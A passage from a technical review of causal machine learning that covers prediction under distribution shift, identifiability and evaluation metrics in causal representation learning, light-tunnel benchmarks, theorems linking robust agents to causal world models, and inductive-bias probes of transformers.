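| X only | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| X and one proxy | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| X and eight proxies | 1.10 | 1.19 |

Each added proxy lowers both the training error and the increase in error caused by the shift, which is the pattern Nastl and Hardt found in some of their tasks. Knowing the true causal coefficient would not help, because a model that predicts Y = X ignores U and has a test error of 2 + t², or 11 when t is 3. The benefit of the proxies depends on their having the same relationship to U in both environments. If the shift changed that relationship, they would act like r in the earlier example and could make predictions worse.

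### Splitting up predictive information

Reddy and colleagues also offer a general account based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They split the information that a model's prediction carries about the target into six terms.

| Term | Meaning | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional informativeness | Information the features carry about the target within each environment | Added |
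| Variation | Information the features carry about the environment when the target is known | Half subtracted |
| Label shift | Information the target carries about the environment | Half added |
| Feature shift | Information the features carry about the environment | Half added |
| Concept shift | Information the environment carries about the target when the features are known | Half subtracted |
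| Residual | Information about the target that is in the features but not in the prediction | Subtracted |

The split is exact for any model that computes its prediction from the features. It helps explain why forcing features to look the same in every environment can backfire, because doing so removes feature shift, which contributes positively.

Reddy and colleagues then claim that the four middle terms cancel when a hidden confounder affects both X and Y and the causal influence between X and Y runs in only one direction. They conclude that a model should learn relations specific to each environment rather than rely only on invariant ones. However, the terms do not always cancel. Suppose the linear model above has two equally common environments, with means of U so far apart that either X or Y alone identifies the environment. Label shift and feature shift are then about one bit each,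 while variation and concept shift are close to zero, so the four terms add about one bit to the total.

The evidence that hidden confounding is common in these datasets is also weak. Reddy and colleagues estimate all four kinds of shift in eight TableShift datasets and treat their presence as a sign of hidden confounding. But a change in the mechanism, such as new eligibility rules for a benefit, could produce the same shifts. For seven of the datasets, their estimates of concept shift are between 1.88 and 2.13, although a yes-or-no target can carry at most one bit of information. Hidden confounding is a plausible explanation for Nastl and Hardt's results, but these measurements do not establish it.

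Reddy and colleagues' accuracy figures are more useful. They sorted the features as Nastl and Hardt did and averaged the results over datasets and five random hyperparameter settings. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) | 81.2%, 69.9% | 84.8%, 76.7% | 85.2%, 77.0% |
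| Ordinary neural network | 80.5%, 69.7% | 81.9%, 73.8% | 83.6%, 73.3% |
| GroupDRO | 80.9%, 69.6% | 83.8%, 73.5% | 78.4%, 72.3% |
| IRM | 67.9%, 61.2% | 68.2%, 63.0% | 71.2%, 64.9% |
| V-REx | 54.4%, 56.6% | 62.3%, 63.5% | 59.7%, 63.1% |

The causal features have the lowest out-of-distribution accuracy with every method. For three of the five methods, the arguably causal features do slightly better out of distribution than all features. With boosted trees, accuracy rises by 7.1 points from the causal features to all features, and 6.8 of those points come from moving to the arguably causal set. Most of the benefit may therefore come from including more of the likely causes rather than clearly non-causal features. The models were not tuned, so differences of about a point mean little, and the figures do not overturn Nastl and Hardt's result.

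The slides for their 2026 conference talk, *When Shifts Happen*, give newer figures for three methods. Accuracy in and out of distribution is 83.7% and 80.9% for the ordinary neural network, 82.5% and 79.6% for GroupDRO, and 67.7% and 65.5% for IRM. The three methods rank in the same order as before, but the neural network now loses under 3 points of accuracy instead of about 10. The size of such losses evidently depends heavily on the experimental set-up.

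### When knowing the causes helps

In June 2026, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, studied a more favourable situation, in which the researcher also has a few labelled examples from the new environment. Their main example has two causes of the target, X₁ and X₂, and two effects, X₃ and X₄:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
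X₃ = Y + noise
X₄ = Y + noise

All the noise terms have variance 1. In the new environment, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each receive an extra shift of size t, while the equations for Y and X₄ stay the same. The table gives each predictor's error in the new environment after training on plentiful data from the old one.

| Features used | Error in the new environment | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
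| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the stable effect X₄ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

Using all four features is best until t reaches √1.5 (about 1.22). Beyond that, the best choice is the two causes plus X₄, an effect of the target. The causes alone are never the best of the three feature sets, and they beat the full set only when t exceeds about 2.45.

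Knowing only some of the causes can be worse than knowing none. If the training data came from two environments that differed only in X₁, invariant causal prediction would correctly identify X₁ as a cause. But a predictor that uses only X₁ has an error of 2 + t² in the new environment, because it leaves out X₂, which also shifts.

A researcher who does not know t must use the labelled examples to choose between predictors. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two predictors' errors in the new environment. With far fewer examples, no method can reliably get the benefit of the better predictor. Their guarantee of success also requires a minimum number of examples that grows with the number of features. In the example, the gap in error between the full set and the best stable set is 0.83 when t is 3 but only 0.02 when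 t is 1.3, so choosing correctly would take about 40 times as many examples in the second case, although the choice also matters much less there.

Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large shift, and even then only if the candidate features are stable. Kostin and colleagues also tried their method on gene activity measurements, using interventions on different genes as the environments. No set of genes passed the invariance test, probably because many variables were unmeasured, so they had to consider all 512 possible subsets.

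### From transfer to causes, and back

Unless relying on non-causal features lowers accuracy in the test environment, good transfer is not evidence that a model uses causes. Nastl and Hardt's results give little reason to expect such a drop in ordinary tabular data. When the columns have names, an evaluator can check for one by training a second model without the likely causes. If the second model transfers about as well as the first, accuracy in that environment cannot show which features the first model uses.

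Poor transfer is equally weak evidence that a model does not use causal features. In the example with a hidden confounder, the model trained only on X, a direct cause, still sees its error rise from 1.5 to 3.75. With enough labelled data from the new environment, an evaluator can refit the model to see which parameters change. In the example with r, refitting changes the weight on r and leaves the weight on x at 1, which suggests that r is an unstable non-causal feature. In the example with the confounder, the weight on X stays the same and only the constant term changes, so the loss of accuracy comes from something outside the model's inputs.

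## Testing representations against known causal variables

Nastl and Hardt could sort features by their causal role because surveys and hospital records have named columns. The features that a network computes from an image's pixels have no names, so an evaluator needs data that include the causal variables' true values to check whether the features match them. Comparing features with these values can reveal whether a representation has mixed the variables. An invariance test cannot reveal this, because an invertible recoding of the features never changes its result.

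### What identifiability theorems promise

Causal representation learning aims to recover causal variables, and often their causal graph, from data that mix them. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) describe the usual set-up in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*. Hidden variables Z₁, …, Zₙ follow a causal model, and an unknown smooth, one-to-one function f turns them into the observed data, X = f(Z). The task is to learn, from X alone, an encoder that inverts f.

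Without further assumptions, the problem has no unique solution. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables. Then (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussian variables, and no amount of data on X could show which pair generated it. An identifiability theorem gives assumptions that rule out such alternatives, along with the ambiguity that remains. Most theorems promise one of two results:

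- **Recovery element by element.** Each learned feature is an invertible function of exactly one true variable, Ẑ_π(i) = φᵢ(Zᵢ), where π is some reordering. In linear models φᵢ only rescales the variable, but in general it can also bend the scale, for example by replacing a brightness with its logarithm.
- **Recovery in blocks.** A group of features is an invertible function of a group of true variables. Nothing leaks in from outside the group, but the variables within it may stay mixed.

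Recovering each variable separately usually requires many interventions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises a result showing that, in linear models, one perfect intervention per hidden variable is enough and, in the worst case, necessary. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that soft interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes but keep the links, can leave part of the causal graph undetermined.

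Acartürk and colleagues list six assumptions behind the strongest results for general non-linear functions f. Each intervention changes a single variable and cuts it off from its causes. The interventions come in pairs on the same variable, and the two in each pair differ enough. The samples are independent, and the learner knows the number of hidden variables. With five variables, the paired interventions would require ten sets of interventional data.

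Acartürk and colleagues replace the four assumptions about interventions with weaker ones, but guarantee only block recovery of the group of variables that the interventions change. The group must include all the direct causes of its members, and the interventions together must affect it in as many independent directions as it has variables. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves recovery of the variables and the graph, up to minor ambiguities, for more general changes of environment, but all its experiments are simulations.

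### Finding variables through invariance

In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue that many of these theorems share one idea. Some group of hidden variables has a property that stays the same across two or more data sets, and the learner looks for features with that property. For instance, if two cameras film the same scene, the positions of the objects are the same in both views. If an experimenter intervenes on one variable, the variables it does not influence keep the same distributions. Invariant risk minimisation and V-REx also fit this scheme, with prediction error as the stable property.

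Yao, Rancati and colleagues prove that learned features recover the stable variables as a block if the features have the stable property in every data set that shares it and keep all the information about the stable variables. They present 30 earlier results as special cases.

The theorem requires at least two data sets that share the property. The learner must know which ones they are and, generally, how many variables are stable. The most demanding requirement is that the property must fail whenever any other variable enters the features. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are independent, and Z₁ has the same distribution in two environments, while Z₂ has mean 1 in the first and −1 in the second, with the same Gaussian noise. Then Z₂² has the same distribution in both environments, and so does Z₁ + Z₂². An encoder that outputs Z₁ + Z₂² and Z₂ loses no information, and its first feature is stable but mixes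 the two variables. A third environment in which Z₂ had mean 2 would reveal the mixing.

The stable property need not come from a real intervention. Yao, Rancati and colleagues simulated a chain, Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, and replaced Z₂ with fresh random values while Z₃ continued to follow the old ones. No real intervention could do this, because changing Z₂ would also change Z₃. A standard method still recovered the two stable variables. The learned block explained 86% of the variance in Z₁ and 87% in Z₃, but only 7% in Z₂. Recovering the right variables is therefore not evidence about which causes which. Determining causal directions requires real interventions or assumptions about the graph.

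### The mean correlation coefficient

Researchers usually measure recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each true variable with one learned feature, takes the absolute correlation within each pair, and averages them, using the pairing that gives the highest average:

MCC = max over π of (1/n) Σᵢ |corr(Zᵢ, Ẑ_π(i))|

Perfect recovery gives an MCC of 1, but the score can mislead when the causal variables are correlated, as they usually are. Suppose that two variables, Z₁ and Z₂, each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, and that a representation copies Z₁ into both of its slots. The slots' correlations with their matched variables are 1 and 0.9, so the MCC is 0.95, although the representation contains nothing about Z₂ beyond what can be predicted from Z₁. A representation made of the sum and the difference of Z₁ and Z₂ keeps all the information about both variables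 but scores only 0.60.

| Representation | MCC | Information kept | Variables separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Z₁, Z₂) | 1.00 | All | Yes |
| (Z₁, Z₁) | 0.95 | Only Z₁ | No |
| (Z₁ + Z₂, Z₁ − Z₂) | 0.60 | All | No |

If the two variables were independent, the copy would score 0.5, so an MCC is hard to interpret without knowing the correlations among the true variables. R², the share of a variable's variance that a feature explains, has the same weakness, since Z₁ explains 81% of the variance of Z₂ here.

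### The T-MEX score

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, propose a score that allows for these correlations, which they call test-based measurement exclusivity, or T-MEX. It has three steps:

1. Write down which true variables each feature should depend on, with a 1 for each expected dependence and a 0 elsewhere.
2. For each feature and each true variable, test whether the two are independent given all the other true variables. Record a 1 if the test rejects independence and a 0 if it does not.
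3. Count the entries where the two tables differ.

A low score is good. For the copied representation, and with tests that make no errors, the tables are as follows:

| Feature | Depends on Z₁, given Z₂ | Depends on Z₂, given Z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| First slot (contains Z₁) | expected 1, found 1 | expected 0, found 0 |
| Second slot (contains Z₁) | expected 0, found **1** | expected 1, found **0** |

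Two of the four entries are wrong, so T-MEX is 2. The second slot is correlated with Z₂, but the correlation disappears once Z₁ is held fixed. The sum and difference also score 2, because each depends on both variables.

Real tests make errors. If a representation has the right structure, the expected score is at most

α × (number of expected 0s) + (1 − β) × (number of expected 1s),

where α is the test's false-rejection rate and β its power, the chance that it detects a real dependence. With five variables, five features and α = 0.05, false rejections alone could add one mismatch on average. A score of 1 out of 25 would then be no cause for concern.

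Yao, Huang and colleagues compared T-MEX with R² in a simulation with three correlated hidden variables, in which one feature should have encoded only Z₁.

| Model | T-MEX, out of 3 | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Well trained, then mixed with Z₂ and Z₃ | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

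Mixing in Z₂ and Z₃ lowered the R² for both, so an evaluator who wanted low values there would have preferred the corrupted model. T-MEX detected the corruption every time.

T-MEX tests whether a feature depends on a variable, but not how strongly. With enough data, it treats a feature containing a trace of Z₂ the same as one containing a full copy. A feature equal to Z₁² would also pass as a measurement of Z₁, although it doesn't preserve the sign of Z₁. Reporting R² alongside T-MEX would reveal the lost information.

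### Valid for which question

A representation can be good enough to answer one causal question but not another. Yao, Huang and colleagues call a representation causally valid for a particular calculation if replacing the true variables with the learned features does not change the answer.

In their simulation, the researchers estimated the average effect of Z₄ on Z₅, both of which they measured directly. Z₁ influences both, so they had to adjust for it. Any invertible recoding of Z₁ will do, provided that the adjustment is flexible enough to handle it. Several confounders could even stay mixed together, so block recovery would be enough. If the learned feature were the outcome instead of the confounder, recoding it could make the estimate wrong. Doubling every value would double the estimated effect, and a non-linear recoding could distort it in ways that nobody could correct without knowing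 the true scale.

Yao, Huang and colleagues also tried T-MEX on real videos of ants from a randomised experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changes how often the ants groom each other. A network classified each frame as showing grooming or not. Its errors bias the estimated effect if they differ between exposed and unexposed ants, so T-MEX tests whether the network's output still depends on exposure once the true behaviour is known. The researchers trained 2,400 models and kept those with more than 80% accuracy. Among these, the models with a T-MEX of 1 had a larger average bias than those with a T-MEX of 0 (p = 0.0047).

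Yao, Rancati and colleagues had earlier trained networks on the same videos with the V-REx penalty. When the labelled frames came from only some of the experiments, a moderate penalty cut the bias from 100% of the true effect to 20%, while very strong penalties made the bias worse. So an invariance penalty can help answer a real causal question, but this result does not show that the network had separated grooming from everything else in the video.

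### The light tunnel

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests whether existing methods can recover known variables from a physical device. The device is a light tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarisers in between. The experimenters set the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs (R, G and B) and the angles of the polarisers (θ₁ and θ₂). These five inputs are the true causal variables, and the camera images and sensor readings are the data.

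The optics are well understood. The simplest model in *The Causal Chambers* (2024), which introduced the device, gives the colour in the image as

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) × (R, G, B)/255.

Turning the polarisers 60 degrees apart leaves a quarter of the light. In this idealised model, five inputs produce only three numbers, so no method could recover the inputs from the image. Halving the brightness of all three LEDs would look the same as turning aligned polarisers 45 degrees apart. Real images contain more information, because the polarisers dim some colours more than others and the lens and frames leave small traces. As a check, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network with the true inputs as labels, and it predicted them with an R² of 0.976 on one data set and 0.914 on another. The images therefore do contain information about the inputs, but the traces of the angles are subtle, which makes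 the inputs harder to recover.

They chose one method from each of three families:

- **Contrastive learning** compares ordinary data with data from interventions on one input at a time. It received 10,000 images from each of six environments. The inputs followed a linear causal model, and each intervention shifted the mean of one input by at least seven standard deviations of its noise.
- **Multiview learning** looks for inputs that several kinds of measurement share. It received the images, a set of light and current readings that depend only on the LEDs, and a separate sensor reading for each angle.
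- **CITRIS** learns from sequences. It received 80,000 consecutive observations for training, along with a record of which input the experimenters had changed at each step.

All three failed to recover the inputs. To find out why, Gamella and colleagues replaced the tunnel with a simulator that turns the same inputs into similar images and readings but adds no noise.

| Method and measure | Best possible | Real tunnel | Simulator |
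|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive, errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, average R² with the matching input | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, highest R² with a different input | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

A reversed arrow counts as two errors in the causal graph. On the real data, the contrastive method also produced very different graphs across its five runs. Since it did much better on the simulator, Gamella and colleagues conclude that it is highly sensitive to noise in the images. The method's theory allows for a simple kind of noise, but its implementation assumes none, and in the tunnel the strength of the noise varies with the angles. The simulator may also leave out other details of real images, so adding noise to its output would test this explanation more directly. Even the MCC of 0.891 may overstate the method's performance, because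 the inputs are correlated and this raises the score.

The other two methods also failed on the simulator, so noise cannot be the main explanation. The multiview method usually predicted the inputs shared by two measurements better than the other inputs, but it did not separate the two angles. It failed to isolate θ₂ even though one of its measurements was an almost perfect linear reading of that angle. CITRIS did badly in nearly every respect, and Gamella and colleagues could not find the cause. They had left out a step of its original procedure that uses the true variables to choose among trained models, because nobody would know those variables in practice. To rule out errors in their own code, they had first run all three methods on synthetic data like those in the original papers. They attribute much of the trouble to the methods' dependence on details such as network architecture and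 training settings.

The experiment used real hardware, but its scope was narrow. A computer program chose the inputs according to an artificial causal model, so only the step from inputs to measurements was real. Success would also have proved little, because a method that works on one simple device may fail elsewhere. The failures are more informative, though one method per family is a small sample.

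Three papers from 2026 use the tunnel to test prediction rather than recovery of its inputs. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* trains classifiers in two environments and tests them in a third. Kostin and colleagues fit linear models to CLIP's fixed features of the tunnel's images. *CIDER-FM* uses the same benchmark data to predict how a change in the red LED affects a light sensor when the model has no data on the polarisers. Good results on these tasks would not show that a representation has a separate feature for each input. Acartürk and colleagues try to recover hidden variables, but from videos of a simulated robot. They report that their features keep significant information about the relevant block even when the data violate several of the theory's assumptions.

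### Data sets, repeatability and combined scores

Problems with repeating results also occur outside the tunnel. In *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026) reran the public code of CausalVAE, a widely used method, ten times on each of two synthetic data sets. They used the maximal information coefficient, which runs from 0 to 100%, to measure how closely features matched variables.

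| Data set | Original paper | Average of ten runs | Average of the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1% | 69.1% | 81.2% |
| Flow Noise | 72.1% | 57.3% | 74.1% |

Choosing the best runs could explain the published figure for Flow Noise but not the one for Pendulum. The public code does not cover the original paper's experiments on photos of faces.

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed also criticise the data. The face photos come from CelebA, and researchers draw causal graphs over four yes-or-no attributes, such as gender, smiling, open eyes and open mouth. One graph has gender as a cause of open eyes, with no evident justification. In another, age and gender are independent, although they are clearly related in the photos. A high score against such a graph measures agreement with the researchers' assumptions. Some of Sadeghi and Abd Almageed's objections go too far. They reject age as a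 cause of baldness because some young people are bald, but a cause need not determine its effect.

They propose combining eight measures into one "origami" score, named after a chart they use because the area of an ordinary radar chart depends on the order of its axes. After normalisation, the score is the average of the eight measures. On Pendulum, it ranks CausalVAE last of three models, with 0.534 against 0.590 and 0.586. But on the four measures of how well features match variables, CausalVAE averages 0.60 and the other two models 0.44 and 0.42. It comes last overall because it produces worse images. The separate measures are therefore a better guide than the overall score to whether a representation captures causal variables.

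### The price of known variables

Evaluators can make this comparison only when they know the true variables, which usually means using small or artificial systems. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) list ten earlier benchmarks, nine of which provide the true variables, with at most ten variables each. Their own benchmark has about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of people, moving objects, robots and traffic, with 3 to 129 variables per scene, but graphics software generated all of it. They report that existing methods still struggle with complex images. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses CausalVerse because the true variables are difficult to obtain for real data.

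Researchers usually use accuracy in new environments as a proxy for whether a network has captured causal structure. This accuracy can be measured on ordinary images, but it doesn't show whether the network has separated the causal variables or found a mixture of them that happens to predict well. An evaluator can partly address this problem by testing a training method on a system with known variables before applying it to real data. Failing this test is a good reason to distrust the method's representations elsewhere, but passing supports them only if the real data meet the same assumptions. For a chest X-ray, nobody can check most of those assumptions.

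The choice of "true" variables also needs justification. Hue, saturation and brightness describe the light from the tunnel's lamp as completely as the three LED levels do, but a representation that encoded them would score lower because each one mixes the LED levels. The LED levels are the better standard here because the experimenter can set each one separately. In a photo of a face or a lung, it is often unclear which quantities could change independently.

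Labelling only the variables that matter for one causal question takes less work. For the ant videos, annotators had to record only whether the ants were grooming, because the exposure was already known from the experiment. The resulting T-MEX score applies to real data, but only to that one question.

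## When robust performance implies a learned causal model

A model can transfer well on ordinary tabular data without relying on causes, but not if it must make nearly the best decision under a very large set of shifts. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an observer could work out an approximate causal model of the environment from the decisions alone of an agent that meets this requirement. An agent here is any system that turns observations into a decision, including an image classifier.

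### The theorem

The agent observes some of the environment's variables, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on both. Its regret is

δ = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy,

where a policy is a rule for choosing decisions, and both averages refer to the same shifted environment.

The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the other variables. Examples are setting it to a value, adding a constant to it, or swapping 0 and 1. A mixture applies one of several such interventions at random, with known probabilities. The theorem makes these assumptions:

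- The decision does not affect the variables that determine the utility. Diagnosis from an X-ray qualifies, but steering a robot does not.
- The best decision depends on how likely the different states of the environment are.
- The list of variables includes every common cause, although the agent need not observe them all.
- The observer knows the utility function.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred, and its regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions.

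If δ is zero, an observer can use the agent's decisions to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility, directly or indirectly. If δ is small, the errors in these probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the observer may miss weak causal links but will not add false ones. The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

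### Reading a probability from a change of decision

Suppose an agent decides whether to treat people it cannot examine. Treating a sick person yields 4 more units of utility than not treating them, and treating a healthy person yields 1 less. An observer wants to find p, the probability of disease among people exposed to a chemical.

The observer describes a mixture to the agent. With probability q, an intervention exposes the person to the chemical, and otherwise an intervention makes the person healthy. The person is then sick with probability qp, so the average gain from treatment is

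4qp − (1 − qp) = 5qp − 1.

Treatment is the better choice once q exceeds 1/(5p). If the agent starts treating at q = 0.5, then p = 1/(5 × 0.5) = 0.4.

The observer repeats this for people kept away from the chemical. If the agent would not treat them, the second intervention has to make people sick instead of healthy. The gain from treatment is then 4 − 5q(1 − p), so if the agent stops treating at q = 0.89, the observer can infer that p = 0.1. Since 0.4 and 0.1 differ, exposure causes the disease. If the first variable had been a symptom, forcing it to appear would not have made anyone ill, and the two probabilities would have been equal.

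The proof extends this to larger graphs by starting with the variables that directly affect the utility and working backwards through their causes, finding one probability at a time.

An agent with some regret may change its decision slightly too early or too late. If it changes at the same two points as before, but its regret could be as high as δ, the observer can only place each probability within a range:

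| Largest possible regret | Probability if exposed | Probability if not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.21 |

In the last row the ranges overlap, so the observer can no longer tell whether exposure matters. Richens and Everitt also tested their procedure on 1,000 random simulated environments with two hidden variables. It recovered the causal graph much more accurately than guessing would, even from agents with fairly high regret.

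### Comparison with a benchmark

The theorem requires far more environments than the four in a benchmark such as PACS. With ten yes-or-no variables and an unknown graph, there are 5,120 probabilities to find, one for each variable under each setting of the other nine. Locating each change of decision to within 0.01 takes about seven shifts, even if the observer halves the interval every time, or about 36,000 shifts in total. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

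The theorem also requires interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, while a benchmark contains only whatever differences exist between its hospitals or image styles. Some of these differences, such as those caused by selective sampling, are not naturally described as interventions.

Benchmarks also don't usually give the model a description of the shift. Richens and Everitt argue that this doesn't affect their conclusion, because an agent that doesn't know the shift still needs all the knowledge it would need if it did. They are right, but such an agent can meet the regret condition only if its observations reveal the shift.

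The theorem concerns agents that adapt their decisions to each shift, whereas invariance methods look for one rule that works everywhere. Colored MNIST shows how large this difference can be. Its test environment is the second training environment with the two colours swapped, which is a local intervention. The shape-only classifier scores 75% there, but an agent that knew about the swap could reverse the colour code and score 90%, so ignoring colour gives a regret of 15 percentage points.

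The theorem therefore does not apply to a model just because it is accurate in a few held-out environments. It is also unclear how to measure regret on most benchmarks, since nobody knows the best achievable accuracy on, say, sketches.

### Behavioural and internal evidence

The theorem shows that an observer can calculate a causal model from the agent's decisions, but not that the agent stores the model. In the example, a simple table could produce all the right decisions by listing the values of q at which to treat. The table would contain 0.5 for exposed people, but not the disease probability of 0.4, which the observer obtains by combining 0.5 with the utilities.

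Regret, like accuracy, depends only on a network's decisions, so low regret is no evidence that its representation has a separate feature for each causal variable. Only interventions on the activations can show what a particular feature does.

Conversely, a network may contain an accurate model of its environment but plan badly, and so have high regret. Inspecting its internals might reveal the model where a behavioural test would not, but the behavioural test works without access to the network's weights.

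One might object that the theorem assumes most of what it proves, since an agent that responds well to every described intervention can already answer many causal questions. Richens and Everitt reply that the agent's decisions concern only one quantity, the utility, yet the relations among all the hidden variables behind it can be recovered from these decisions. This is a real mathematical result, but showing that an agent has low regret under so many interventions would be about as hard for an evaluator as testing its causal knowledge directly.

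### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. Goals can require up to n steps in sequence and can offer a choice between two sequences. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

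The proof again relies on choices. For example, an agent could have to bet on whether an action will lead to a certain state more than k times in n attempts, or at most k times. The value of k at which it changes its bet reveals roughly how likely that transition is. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and goals of 51 steps, this is 0.10 for a perfect agent and 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often as possible. With 5,001 steps, the perfect agent's figure falls to 0.01. So even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But if the agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its policy contains no information about the probabilities, even if it is optimal.

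In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The average error still fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate the formula predicts. This suggests that the worst-case condition is stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

The model in this theorem predicts what follows each action, which is less than a full causal model. If two variables change in the same time step, the transition probabilities are usually compatible with either one causing the other, so an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which causes which. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. They also state that the result does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

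Papers published in 2026 mostly relax the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* replaces worst-case regret with average regret and allows agents to act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the second theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* points out that the earlier proofs give the agent a label for its task or environment and extract the model by varying that label. Without the label, the agent can rely only on its history, so the information must be in its memory. This brings the theory closer to a claim about internal representations, although reading the model from memory requires further conditions.

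### The inductive-bias probe

An evaluator can also test whether a trained network uses a given model of the world when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, do this with what they call an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend limited data in one way and not another. The probe has three steps:

1. Choose a model of the world that assigns a state to every input. For a board game, the state is the position on the board.
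2. Create many small data sets in which the answer depends only on the state, and fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each.
3. Compare the copies' predictions on new inputs. Inputs with the same state should get the same prediction, while inputs with different states should often get different ones.

Their main example is a transformer with 109 million parameters, which they trained to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated sequences. It explained more than 99.99% of the variance in unseen solar systems. Its error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

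In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of this state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

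This does not contradict the theorem of Richens and Everitt. The network predicted orbits without any interventions on masses or forces, so nothing required it to learn a causal model. The experiment does show that a network can predict orbits in unseen systems almost perfectly without tending to use the laws that generated the data.

The comparison with the simple method is not entirely fair, because that method received the planet's mass and the network did not. The force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The network still did badly when they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The five formulas are weaker evidence that the network applies a different law to each sample, because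 a formula search on inaccurate predictions could return a different answer each time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to the transformer's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. According to the reply, transformers can learn a Newtonian model once their design favours spatial smoothness, stability and reliance on recent positions. The length of the history they receive also affects which model they learn. If so, the original result applies to one kind of network and training, and does not show that predicting sequences can never lead to physical laws.

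### Does the probe predict transfer?

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The table shows the transformer's scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The last column gives its accuracy after fine-tuning to judge which player has more pieces on the board.

| Transformer | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions | Accuracy on the new task |
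|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Pretrained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |

The pretrained network chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but its probe scores were no better than those of the untrained one, partly because it tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Yet pretraining raised its accuracy on the new task by 20 points, so it had learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

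Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores transfer better, with correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between a combined score and accuracy on three new tasks. But the correlations calculated from their published scores are negative (−0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so networks with better combined scores transferred worse. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this, but the correlations remain negative without it. The probe may still measure how a network extends very small data sets, but these results do not support using it to predict transfer.

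In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three general-purpose language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the force at ten of those points. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Within one solar system, the models only had to notice that the number falls with the square of the distance, but most of their predictions were poor. The test covered five solar systems and involved no fine-tuning, so it is not a full inductive-bias probe. The models date from 2025, and the results may not apply to the more capable models that have since replaced them.

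## Testing probes on language models across datasets

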